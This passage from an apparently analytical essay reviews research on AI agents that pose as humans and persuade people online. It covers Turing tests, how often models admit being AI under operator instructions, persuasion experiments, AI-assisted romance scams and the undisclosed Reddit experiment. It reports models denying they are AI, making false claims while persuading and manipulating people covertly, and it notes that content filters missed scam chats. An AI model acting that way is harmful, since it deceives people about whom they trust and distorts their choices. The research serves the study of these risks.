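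In the second study, 2,400 people in six countries each talked to one of four versions of the chatbot, which had one, both or neither of two changes. The first changed its presentation, adding a human name, emoji, informal language and irregular delays before replies. The second made it more sociable, so that it showed empathy and warmth, asked follow-up questions and matched the user's style. On a five-point scale, the first change raised human-likeness by 0.20, the second by 0.18, and both together by 0.39, about the sum of the two. Participants did not see any version as more intelligent, competent or conscious than the one with neither change.

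These effects are much smaller than Kadambi and colleagues' effect of warmth, even allowing for the shorter scale. One likely reason is that each participant, like most people who use a chatbot, saw a single version and had nothing to compare it with. Participants wrote more to the human-like versions, but in a game where they could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, they gave the most and least human-like versions almost the same amount. Both changes together raised human-likeness significantly in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. These national differences are uncertain because only about 100 people in each country saw each version.

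In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) tested a longer list of behaviours, including first-person pronouns, expressions of empathy and claims to have feelings, a body or a personal history. They had 1,101 people each talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first instructed to show these behaviours often and the second rarely. The first version scored 4 out of 5 on a standard questionnaire about human-likeness and the second 3.25. Participants' own descriptions of the first version also scored as more human on AnthroScore.

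The experiment shows that the behaviours together cause anthropomorphism. Because the two versions differed in all of these behaviours at once, the effect of an invented childhood can't be separated from that of the word "I". Experiments that isolated warmth and empathy support their effect on anthropomorphism, but there is no such evidence for first-person claims.

First-person language is also hard to classify. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, a study of ChatGPT's replies, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) sorted human-like expressions into 17 types. One of their examples is "As an AI language model, I can understand that", in which the speaker discloses that it is a machine but also claims to understand. The researchers say they interpreted the replies generously, and they did not test how readers react to them. Still, the example shows why an agent that discloses it is a machine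 may still seem human.

The evidence that human-like behaviour builds up over repeated turns is weaker than it first appears. In simulated five-turn conversations, Ibrahim and colleagues found that for nine of their 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn. But a rare behaviour that was equally likely on every turn would first appear after the opening turn about 80% of the time, because four of the five turns come after it. They also found that a human-like reply was more likely to follow another human-like reply. One such reply could lead to the next, or conversations about friendship could draw them out throughout. Longer conversations give an agent more opportunities to seem human, but an experiment comparing short conversations with long ones is needed to test whether the impression itself grows with each turn.

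### Degrees of posing as a human

A mistake like the resident's usually happens only with some help from the operator. An agent poses as a human when its operator presents it so that people will take it for a person, and operators can do this to different degrees.

| Degree | What the account does | Example in the school thread |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Gives no sign of being a machine where readers expect people | An account with an ordinary username discusses class sizes |
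| Human-looking profile | Adds a personal name, a photograph or a home town | "Karen, Mill Lane" appears beside a picture of a woman |
| Invented biography | Makes false statements about a life | "My daughter would have to cross the ring road" |
| Denial | Claims to be human when someone sincerely asks | "No, I'm not a bot" |

An operator who doesn't disclose that an agent is a machine may or may not be passing it off as a human. Customers who open a chat window on a bank's website at three in the morning may well expect a machine, so a bank that says nothing has hardly posed as anybody. Members of a residents' forum expect to be talking to other residents, so silence there is likely to mislead them. Silence therefore counts as posing only where the operator has reason to think that people will mistake the agent for a human. Denying that the agent is a machine always counts as posing if the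 question is sincere, meaning that the person who asks wants to know and may act on the answer.

Babel and colleagues propose a different scale, with four levels based on how much humanity a system claims for itself. At the lowest level the system is plainly mechanical. At the second it is human-like but keeps reminding users what it is, at the third it speaks of its own intentions, and at the fourth it claims emotions and a lasting self. A companion program that says "I'm an AI, and I missed you" would be at the top of this scale without posing as a human. An unlabelled account that posts only bus times would be near the bottom and would still mislead the forum. The scale is therefore suited to the patient's mistake of seeing an agent as human-like, while the degrees of posing are suited to the resident's mistake of taking one for a human.

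Suppose a resident writes down three objections to the closure, has a language model turn them into paragraphs and posts the result under her own name. She is not operating an agent that poses as a human, because the named author is a real person who holds those views and can answer for them, even if readers give her too much credit for the prose. If the draft mentions a daughter she doesn't have and she posts it anyway, she is lying, but people told this kind of lie on forums long before language models.

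Open role-play isn't posing as a human, as long as the user remembers that it is role-play. A user who sets up a companion program as a sea captain expects the captain to insist that he is flesh and blood. *RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, lists companionship among the settings in which people become unsure what they are talking to, because their awareness may fade over time. If the user steps out of the story and sincerely asks whether the captain is human, his usual answer becomes a real denial of being an AI. The question may be worded exactly as it was within the story, which makes the change hard for the model to recognise.

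The third case is an account whose posts a person approves. If a campaign worker reads each of the false parent's posts before publishing it, the account still poses as a parent who does not exist. If the worker uses her own name and reads every post before approving it, she is in the same position as the resident with the polished paragraphs. The case is less clear if she approves 200 posts a day under her own name without reading them, because readers wrongly believe that she is the one answering them. A fair test is whether she could explain and defend the posts to a neighbour who stopped her in the street.

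### How well people detect agents

The computer scientist Alan Turing proposed a test in 1950 in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 students and 158 people recruited online, who played 1,023 games. In each game, a judge talked to both parties at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. A machine that judges cannot tell from a person would be judged the human in about half of its games.

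| System | Share of games in which judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human more often than they picked the real person. They picked the same model only half as often when its instructions just told it to convince the judge that it was human. The persona was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who used slang, left out full stops, mostly wrote fewer than five words at a time and did not pretend to know much about the world. Much of this made the model appear less competent. When judges identified the human correctly, one of their more reliable reasons was that the person didn't know something an AI would have known.

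ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, did about as well as GPT-4o at passing as human, though GPT-4o could outperform it at practically any other task. Several judges thought ELIZA was human because it was unpleasant, and one said, "I don't think AI would be so rude". Warmth makes a machine seem more human-like to people who know it is a machine, but it can give the machine away to people who are trying to spot one.

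The judges' questions help explain their errors. In 61% of games they made small talk about daily life or personal details. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see how the other party would react, or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", and least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. The successful methods would seem strange if a resident tried them on a neighbour in the school thread.

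A 2026 successor suggests that newer models need less help from a researcher's persona. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 and let the model write its own role instructions from the description given to the human players. They expected it to fail, because models see comparatively little Finnish in training and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. They scored the judges as follows:

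identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A ratio of 1 means that every judge was right, and guessing would give 0. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 were undecided, so the ratio was 1/36, or about 0.03. The model passed by the researchers' criterion. But with so few games, the true ratio could plausibly lie between about −0.3 and 0.36, and at 0.36 the judges would be right roughly two times in three.

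The reasons the Finnish judges gave are more informative than the overall result. When they relied on language, especially on colloquial expressions as a sign of a human author, their ratio across individual answers fell to −0.35. They were wrong far more often than right and would have done better to ignore style. The ratio was 0.14 when they looked for memories, tastes and other signs of a personal life, and 0.29 when they probed for the known limits of language models, though on only 24 answers. Segersven and Henttonen also recall an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model handled climbing slang and facts well but could not talk convincingly about fear.

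Shared experience may help some communities recognise agents posing as humans. Jones and Bergen's students, who could ask about campus life, mistook Llama with a persona for the human in 45% of games, compared with 65% among people recruited online. Shared experience hardly helped against GPT-4.5 with a persona, which the students judged to be the human 69% of the time. In *A Turing Test for "Localness"* (2025), which studies whether people can recognise if a chat partner is a local, participants identified language models fairly accurately, but they labelled real people "human" and "LLM" almost equally often. Similar errors on a town forum would put about half of the real residents under suspicion of being machines, which would also be a problem.

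Studies of social media posts are closer to the school thread. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) examined whole conversations, like the one in which the ten "parents" back one another up. In it, 203 people compared real online discussions with ones written entirely by language models. They picked out the real discussion 61% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Llama 3 70B produced more convincing threads than GPT-4o, a larger and better-known model, which is another sign that general ability and human-likeness are different things.

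김 (2026), in *“SNS AI 봇, 친근할수록 더 못 알아본다”…탐지율 38% 불과*, a report in a South Korean technology newspaper, describes a simulation by the cybersecurity company Surfshark in which 1,722 participants spotted 50.2% of hostile bots but only 38% of friendly, reasonable ones. This conflicts with the reasoning of the judges who thought ELIZA too rude to be a machine. The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often participants mistook real users for bots, because someone who called every account a bot would identify every bot.

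None of these settings matches a forum exactly. The judges knew that a machine was present and were looking for it, while readers of a local thread normally are not looking for one. This difference would make detection rates higher in the laboratory than on a forum. On the other hand, a resident can watch an account for months or suggest meeting for coffee, which is impossible in a five-minute test.

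The part of premise 2 about mistaken identity is therefore half right. People often mistake agents for humans, but the main cause in these experiments is a suitable persona, which can work by hiding the agent's ability. An operator can write one for a general-purpose model in a few minutes, so the resident's mistake doesn't depend on the special social training described in premise 1. Restricting that training would do little to prevent it.

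### Whether agents admit to being machines

Most people don't ask directly whether they are talking to an AI, even when they want to find out. *RealityTest* asked 784 people from 49 countries what they would say next in a series of imaginary conversations to find out whether the other party was an AI. People asked directly in only 31% of the 3,152 replies. In others, they asked about the other party's life, requested a video call or tried to trip up the software, and 37% of replies contained no recognisable test. Direct questions were least common in situations involving deception, where they would have been most useful. On a dating site, for instance, the question may insult a real match.

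The researchers then asked 17 text models the direct questions, with each model instructed to play a role such as a bank's customer service agent or a companion. They sorted the answers into clear admissions, evasions and claims to be human, as *Disclosure By Design* (2026) also does, and counted only clear admissions as disclosure. Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92%, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest. OpenAI's models ranged from 13% for GPT-4o to 86% for GPT-5.1. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model, so someone who gets an evasive answer might benefit from rephrasing the question.

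In a further test of the most forthcoming text and speech models, disclosure depended heavily on the operator's instructions. The models disclosed that they were AI in 75% to 91% of cases when they had no role to play, and in 52% to 78% when they had one. The instruction "Always stay in character" lowered the rates further, and "Never say you are AI" reduced them to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from close to 90% without a role to under 5% with that last instruction. Evasions count as non-disclosure, so the models did not necessarily lie in all the remaining cases, but under that instruction people who asked directly usually did not get a clear answer. The length of the conversation had no consistent effect.

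A persona can also lead a model to omit that it is an AI, even without an instruction to conceal it. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) reports that models mentioned being an AI in at least 99.8% of replies when they had no professional role, and in 36.2% when they played a professional explaining their expertise. The rate was 60.1% for a financial adviser and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. The questions were about the professional's expertise, so many of the failures were omissions rather than denials, but either could leave a patient believing that a neurosurgeon had answered.

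Models' willingness to admit that they are machines protects the school forum even less than these rates suggest. *RealityTest* found fewer admissions in scenarios built around deception than in customer service, even though none of the role descriptions mentioned disclosure. On a forum, the operator's software also receives the model's reply before anyone sees it, so if the model posing as a parent did admit to being a machine, the software could discard that reply and request another.

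## Persuasion and manipulation

Suppose nobody on the town forum has caught the false parent, and readers of the school thread take her for a neighbour. According to premise 3, this mistake gives the agent influence it would otherwise lack. Not all of that influence is objectionable. A resident who comes to oppose the closure because of correct bus times has little to complain about, but a resident moved by sympathy for a child who doesn't exist has good reason to object. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of this difference, and the same post can be manipulative on one account but not on another.

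### Rival accounts of manipulation

In its broad sense, persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish between rational persuasion, coercion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers people reasons they can weigh for themselves, and coercion leaves them only one acceptable option. In both cases, people know what is happening to them. Manipulation, on this account, is hidden influence, which steers people's decisions in ways they don't notice and could not easily notice.

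Their example is someone who loves martinis but has good reason not to drink. If his friends parade martinis in front of him, they tempt him openly and he makes up his own mind. Suppose other friends secretly agree to share articles about how fattening alcohol is, knowing he will see them. They are manipulating him, even if every article is accurate and he himself thinks he should drink less, because he doesn't know about their plan and so can't take it into account when he decides.

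A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, yet many people would call the nagging manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) uses this case, along with guilt trips and peer pressure, to challenge the hidden-influence account. Some defenders of the account reply that manipulators hide their intentions, if not their methods, but the teenager's intention is also plain. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a companion article by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, adds that online manipulation exploits weaknesses in people's decision-making. Exploiting weaknesses describes guilt trips better than hidden influence does, but the article's definition still requires the influence to be covert.

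In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. On his account, to manipulate someone is to try to make their mental states fall short of these ideals, as Shakespeare's Iago does when he fills Othello with unfounded suspicion. Susser and colleagues object that the friends with the articles manipulate the drinker even though they bring him closer to the ideal. Nagging is also a problem for this account, since a parent can give in without acquiring a false belief. In 2025, Noggle widened the account to cover mistakes in general, including acting against one's own better judgement under pressure.

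Philosophers also differ on who sets the ideal. Noggle's 1996 version uses the manipulator's own view of what is true or fitting, so a campaign group that spreads a wrong figure for class size does not manipulate anyone if it sincerely believes the figure. Others use an objective standard. Language models make the question of intention even harder. According to *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), an account based on trickery suits a fraudster who uses a model as a tool, but it works less well when a system manipulates people without anyone intending it.

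Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, had such unintended cases in mind. They describe four features that a definition for AI might use:

- **Incentive:** influencing people raises the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning how the influence will serve an objective, and so does it reliably and not by accident.
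- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** people end up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

Researchers can look for an incentive to influence people by drawing a causal diagram. The incentive exists if a path leads from the system's action, through a person's state of mind, to the reward. For example, if a clinic trains its booking assistant using patients' ratings as the reward, the assistant has an incentive to influence moods, because a soothing reply improves the patient's mood and a better mood raises the rating. The assistant may never act on this incentive, which is why intent is a separate feature of manipulation.

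Carroll and colleagues find difficulties with all four features and do not settle on a definition. Judging harm, for instance, requires estimating how someone's opinions would have developed otherwise, and people often change their minds for good reasons. They think covertness is probably necessary because, in their view, people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. That distinction seems too simple, since a parent who reluctantly buys a phone because a child keeps asking for one has hardly been coerced.

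*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) defines both terms only by the effect on the audience, so neither requires intent or covertness. Whether models have intentions is controversial, and a model that talks people into buying a harmful product is dangerous whether or not it has them. Covertness is not required because political advertisements can manipulate people who know exactly what the advertisements are for. Under Tarsney's definition, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs further from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", in which they have seen all the publicly available information on a matter and have had enough time to think about it. A statement is manipulative if it does the same to their choices.

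Suppose a resident thinks there is a 50% chance that the closure will push class sizes above 30, and would say 70% after reading everything available. A post that lowers her estimate to 40% is deceptive, and so is one that raises it to 95%, because both move her further from 70%. The standard is what she would conclude, not what an expert thinks she should conclude. Tarsney chose this standard so that well-meant deception would also count, such as hiding evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that more people will rightly believe that vaccines are safe. The drawback is that testing even one model directly against it would take thousands of hours of human work, Tarsney estimates.

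### The accounts applied to the school thread

These accounts differ on two cases. In the first, the labelled agent says that classes will grow to 38 pupils, but the council's published figure is 29. In the second, the agent posing as a parent has a false profile but argues only from the correct figures.

| Account | Labelled agent with a false figure | False parent with true figures |
|---|---|---|
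| Hidden influence | Manipulative, because readers can see the label but not the deceit | Manipulative, because readers can't see the campaign behind the post |
| Noggle's ideals (1996) | Manipulative if the campaign group knows that the figure is wrong | Manipulative only to the extent that the group uses the profile to create false beliefs or misplaced sympathy |
| Carroll and colleagues' four features | Partly covert and probably harmful | Highly covert, but the harm is open to dispute |
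| Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions | Manipulative if it moves readers away from the choice they would endorse when fully informed | Not manipulative if fully informed readers would oppose the closure anyway |

The case of the false parent with true figures is very close to that of the friends with the articles, except that the drinker has no idea that anyone is trying to influence him. Readers of a forum know that people post arguments there to change minds, but they don't know whose argument they are reading. A defender of the hidden-influence account therefore has to say that the source of an influence matters as well as its existence. That is plausible in local politics, where people give a neighbour's view more weight than a campaign's.

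Tarsney's account has trouble with the same case. Semi-ideal conditions include only publicly available information, and the campaign group's use of an agent is secret. If the account is taken literally, a resident in those conditions would still believe in the daughter and the ring road, so the post would not count as deceptive even about who wrote it. The same paper proposes that AI-generated content should carry a record of the model and prompt behind it. If the group obeyed such a rule, its use of an agent would become public and the problem would disappear.

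Carroll and colleagues describe incentive and intent as properties of the AI system, but the group may be using a general-purpose model that has never been rewarded for saving a school. The group itself clearly has both the incentive and the intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that one can attribute an intention to an AI based on its designer's aims, the product's purpose, the user's intention or the foreseeable effects. On that approach, the AI posing as a parent has the intention of the group that wrote its instructions.

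For agents on a forum, it makes sense to combine two of these ideas and define manipulation as influence that works by hiding its purpose or exploiting weaknesses in judgement. The philosopher Joel Rudinow suggested a similar definition in 1978. Under this definition, the false parent, a labelled agent that knowingly gives a false figure, and a guilt trip that hides nothing are all manipulative. A labelled agent that unknowingly passes on an error misinforms people but does not manipulate them.

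### What makes a conversation with a model persuasive

The largest body of evidence on how language models change people's minds comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Across conditions, their final ratings averaged 9.4 points higher than those of a control group who had no such conversation.

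| Change | Additional effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | +2.94 |
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | +3.60 |
| A reward model chooses the replies of open models | +2.32 |
| A reward model chooses the replies of developers' finished models | +0.63 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence instead of just to be persuasive | +2.29 |
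| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | +1.59 |
| Personalisation | +0.43 |

Conversation was more persuasive than a written message, by about 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. This suggests social competence, since a model can respond to the other party only in conversation, though some of the advantage may come from quantity, since nine minutes of conversation contain much more material than a 200-word message. A month after participants had talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained, so a shift of ten points would have shrunk to about four.

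The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model chose the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no significant effect. Imitation had produced most of the improvement in Wang and colleagues' SOTOPIA experiments, so the best training method may differ between bargaining and persuasion.

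Hackenburg and colleagues tried three kinds of personalisation. They gave the model the participant's initial rating and reasons, trained it on conversations that included details such as age and party, or gave those details to the reward model. None added more than one point. But a model given no information about a person beforehand can still answer their objections, so all the conversations were somewhat personalised.

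The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies. Emphasizing facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Two strategies did worse than the plain instruction: deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen at length and exchange personal stories, and moral reframing, which adapts an argument to the listener's values. Both require sensitivity to the listener, which makes them much closer to social competence than listing statistics is.

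The researchers then counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. This is good evidence that information matters, but the researchers did not vary the number of claims by itself, and a model told to use evidence may also sound more confident.

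The results for the reward model suggest that information explains only part of the gain. When the reward model chose the open models' replies, they contained only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, this would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The calculation is rough, because the 0.30 figure comes from comparing strategies, but other qualities, such as relevance, tone or tact, may also have made the replies more persuasive.

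### More claims and less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using a model with web search whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but most changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to emphasise facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

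The false claims seem to have been a side effect and not the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A campaign group therefore does not make its labelled agent more persuasive by asking it to lie, but if it asks for as many facts as possible, some of the agent's claims will probably be false. Under Noggle's 1996 account, this would not be manipulation because nobody intends the falsehoods. Under Tarsney's, it would be manipulation if the false claims led residents away from the choice they would endorse when fully informed.

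Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an agent combining the most effective options for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. It would make 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. These estimates apply to people who were paid to take part in a survey. A resident on a forum can stop reading after one sentence, and the researchers question how many people would voluntarily sit through a long, dense political discussion.

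Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, reused the facts-and-evidence instructions with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, in July 2026. The shift was again large, at 12.6 points among people who talked to the model without seeing any notice. However, the researchers chose 60 issues on which people had proved relatively easy to sway, and they measured change from before to after the conversation without a comparison group that had no conversation. The figure therefore does not show that newer models are more persuasive.

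### Comparisons with human persuaders

A persuasive agent might still be no more persuasive than a human campaign volunteer. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who earned money when they succeeded. People took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and could earn money for correct answers. During the quiz, some chatted with a person and others with Claude. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

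| Answer that the persuader argued for | Quiz takers who chose it, with Claude | Quiz takers who chose it, with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude was better than the human persuaders at both tasks, and its lead was greater when it argued for wrong answers, perhaps because people already chose the right answer so often that there was little room for persuasion to help. Liu and colleagues suggest Claude did better because it expressed more conviction. Its advantage faded as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders remained about as effective as before. The researchers attribute this to people learning that Claude was unreliable. An agent that posts on a forum for months might lose credibility in the same way, unless most of what it says is true.

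GPT-4 appeared to be more persuasive in debates when it had personal information about its opponent. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment with 820 people. Those who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal information had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than those who debated a person. If half of those who debated a person had moved, about 65% of those who debated this version of GPT-4 would have. Without the personal information, GPT-4's advantage over people was smaller and not statistically significant.

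This result may not conflict with the small effect of personalisation in the British experiments, because the debate figures compare each version of GPT-4 with people rather than with the other version. One version clearly beat people and the other did not, but that doesn't by itself show that the two versions differ from each other. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports mixed results on personalisation, including an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 messages tailored to up to nine personal details did no better on average than one good general message.

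People and models had about the same influence in more natural conversations. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), 200 Hebrew speakers considered five disputed policies, such as a tax on fatty food, by either discussing them freely on the messaging app Telegram or reading short written opinions. Participants changed 19.2% of their answers after talking with a GPT-4 bot and 23.6% after talking with a person. They changed 18.4% after reading a bot's opinions and 21.2% after reading a person's. None of the differences was significant.

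The study thus found no sign that conversation persuades people better than text, contrary to the British result. With only 50 people in each group, however, it could easily have missed an advantage of a few points. The human partners also weren't told to persuade anyone, while the bot was told to be assertive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that results vary widely between studies, largely because of differences in context. A single figure for how much better or worse models are than people would be of little use for predicting what happens on a forum.

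### Whether seeming human adds influence

To test premise 3 directly, researchers have to keep the model the same and change only what people believe about it. Comparing a human partner with a model is not a direct test, because the two write different things and any difference in influence could come from the words.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report that in a 2025 study of conspiracy theories by Boissin and colleagues, talking to a language model persuaded people to about the same degree whether they believed it was an AI or a human. This is the most direct evidence on the part of premise 3 about mistaken identity, and it goes against the premise. In similar conversations described in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, GPT-4 reduced people's belief in their chosen conspiracy theory by about 21%, and the effect was still present two months later.

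Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot also persuaded participants, although 98% to 99% of them said afterwards, even without a label, that they had been talking to an AI. Adding a label made practically no difference, but hardly any participants would otherwise have thought their partner was human, so the result is weak evidence of how a label affects people who would. In the Hebrew study, participants knew in advance whether their partner was a person or a bot. The two had similar influence, although the bot may have offset some distrust of machines with better arguments.

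The other part of premise 3 concerns people who know that an agent is a machine but find it human-like. The evidence for this part isn't favourable either. In the experiments by Kadambi, Schimmelpfennig and their colleagues, a chatbot that seemed more human did not necessarily earn much more trust.

Premise 3 therefore has little support for arguments that people can judge on their merits, such as those from class sizes. The false parent's story about the ring road is different, because it is evidence only if the parent exists. The ten "parents" likewise depend on people mistaking them for real ones.

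The experiments with conspiracy theories and policy arguments are weak evidence about posts like the false parent's. People can decide whether the moon landings happened without a witness on the forum, but residents may well rely on one to learn what the walk to school is like. The experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum is more relevant than most laboratory work because its agents told invented life stories. A fair test would show two groups the same posts from the false parent and tell only one group that she is an agent. If both groups ended up equally opposed to the closure, premise 3 would fail even in the case that seems to suit it best.

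### Trust built over weeks

Romance scams depend heavily on a false identity. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied scams of this kind that end in a fraudulent investment. Workers, many of them victims of human trafficking, message large numbers of strangers and pick out those who seem lonely and have money. They spend weeks or months building a friendship or romance before senior staff steer the victim to a fake trading platform. The researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations, most as low-level scammers. In one division of about 300 people, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust.

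The operators choose personas to avoid awkward questions, much as the researchers did for the Turing test described earlier. One former worker had played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask her for details and would assume that she wasn't after their money. Workers received scripts to copy and paste, and were trained to give victims "emotional value". A language model could easily take over this kind of work, and the interviews show that the scam organisations already use such models widely.

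To test whether a model could build trust by itself, Gressel and colleagues had 22 people exchange messages with two partners for a week. They told participants that both partners were people, but one was a language model instructed to text like a human. Participants reported significantly more trust in the model. They also complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human partner's. If each participant received one request from each partner, the difference is only about six people, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

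Participants in this study believed that both partners were human, so that belief can't explain why they trusted the model more. The model must have gained its advantage from how it wrote, which suggests that social competence can add influence even if a list of facts works better in a political argument. But the study had no group who knew that they were writing to a machine, so it doesn't measure how much of the trust depended on the deception. In an actual scam, much of the trust probably does. A victim who hopes to meet the woman from the beauty industry, and who takes her wealth as proof that her investments work, loses both reasons to go along with her after learning that she is a program.

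The messages that build this trust are mostly innocent in themselves. Three widely used content filters, including one from Meta and one from OpenAI, flagged none of the romance-scam conversations that Gressel and colleagues gave them. A good friend might also ask how someone's day went and remember the answer, and the filters could not detect the purpose behind the friendship.

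## Undisclosed agents in live online discussions

Premise 4, that operators can exploit an agent's influence covertly and at scale, needs evidence from places like the town forum, where nobody has agreed to take part in research. Little such evidence exists, and the most detailed comes from an experiment that the researchers decided not to publish.

### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

The Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView has nearly four million members. A member posts an opinion, for example that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more, and invites others to argue against it. The poster then awards a "delta" to any comment that leads them to reconsider. These awards create a public record of who persuaded whom, which few other places online have.

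Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich used this record to measure how persuasive undisclosed agents were. The team, which has stayed anonymous, described its method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Each comment went through six steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, screened out posts that required knowledge of anything after 2023.
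2. Software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing them for topic and readability.
3. In the personalised condition only, a language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. The system generated 16 draft replies.
5. Another model judged the drafts in pairs, in a knockout tournament of four rounds.
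6. An account posted the winning draft after a random delay, typically of about 15 minutes.

A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content. In the generic and personalised conditions, the drafts came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In the community-aligned condition, they came from a version of GPT-4o that the team fine-tuned on older comments that had earned deltas.

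| Who wrote the comment | What the model had to work with | Share of comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic agent | The post | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.23 |
| Personalised agent | The post and the guesses about the poster | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| Community-aligned agent | The post and training on successful comments | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| Ordinary members | | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

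The researchers also calculated a success rate for each member who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The personalised agent did better than about 99% of these members, and better than 98% of the experts among them, who had each earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

Profiling the posters made almost no difference. With roughly 160 posts in each condition, the gap between 0.17 and 0.18 is about two deltas. This is consistent with the British experiments described earlier, in which personalisation added less than half a point.

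The community-aligned result is more surprising. This agent had learned from the forum's own successful comments but did about half as well as the others. One would expect the opposite if an agent's influence came mainly from sounding like a member of the community. However, a single model wrote all of its drafts, while three models wrote the drafts in the other two conditions, so the difference may be due more to the models than to the style.

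### Weak points in the comparison

The success rates leave out more than half of the posts the agents commented on. The researchers discarded every post that later disappeared from the forum, leaving 478 of 1,061. People who never meant to reconsider are probably more likely to abandon or delete their posts and less likely to award a delta, so the exclusions may well make the agents look more successful than they were.

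If the three conditions were about the same size, the 478 posts earned around 70 deltas, an average rate of 14.6%. In the worst case, where the 583 missing posts earned none, the rate across all 1,061 would be 6.6%, which is less than half as high but still more than double the rate for ordinary members.

No such calculation can fix the comparison with people, because a fair one would have required assigning some posts at random to human writers who each wrote one careful reply. The researchers instead took the human rate from ordinary members' direct replies, some of which were no doubt written quickly. They did check that the agents' speed in replying didn't explain the advantage. They also counted a human reply as successful if the poster awarded a delta anywhere in the discussion beneath it, which favored the human commenters.

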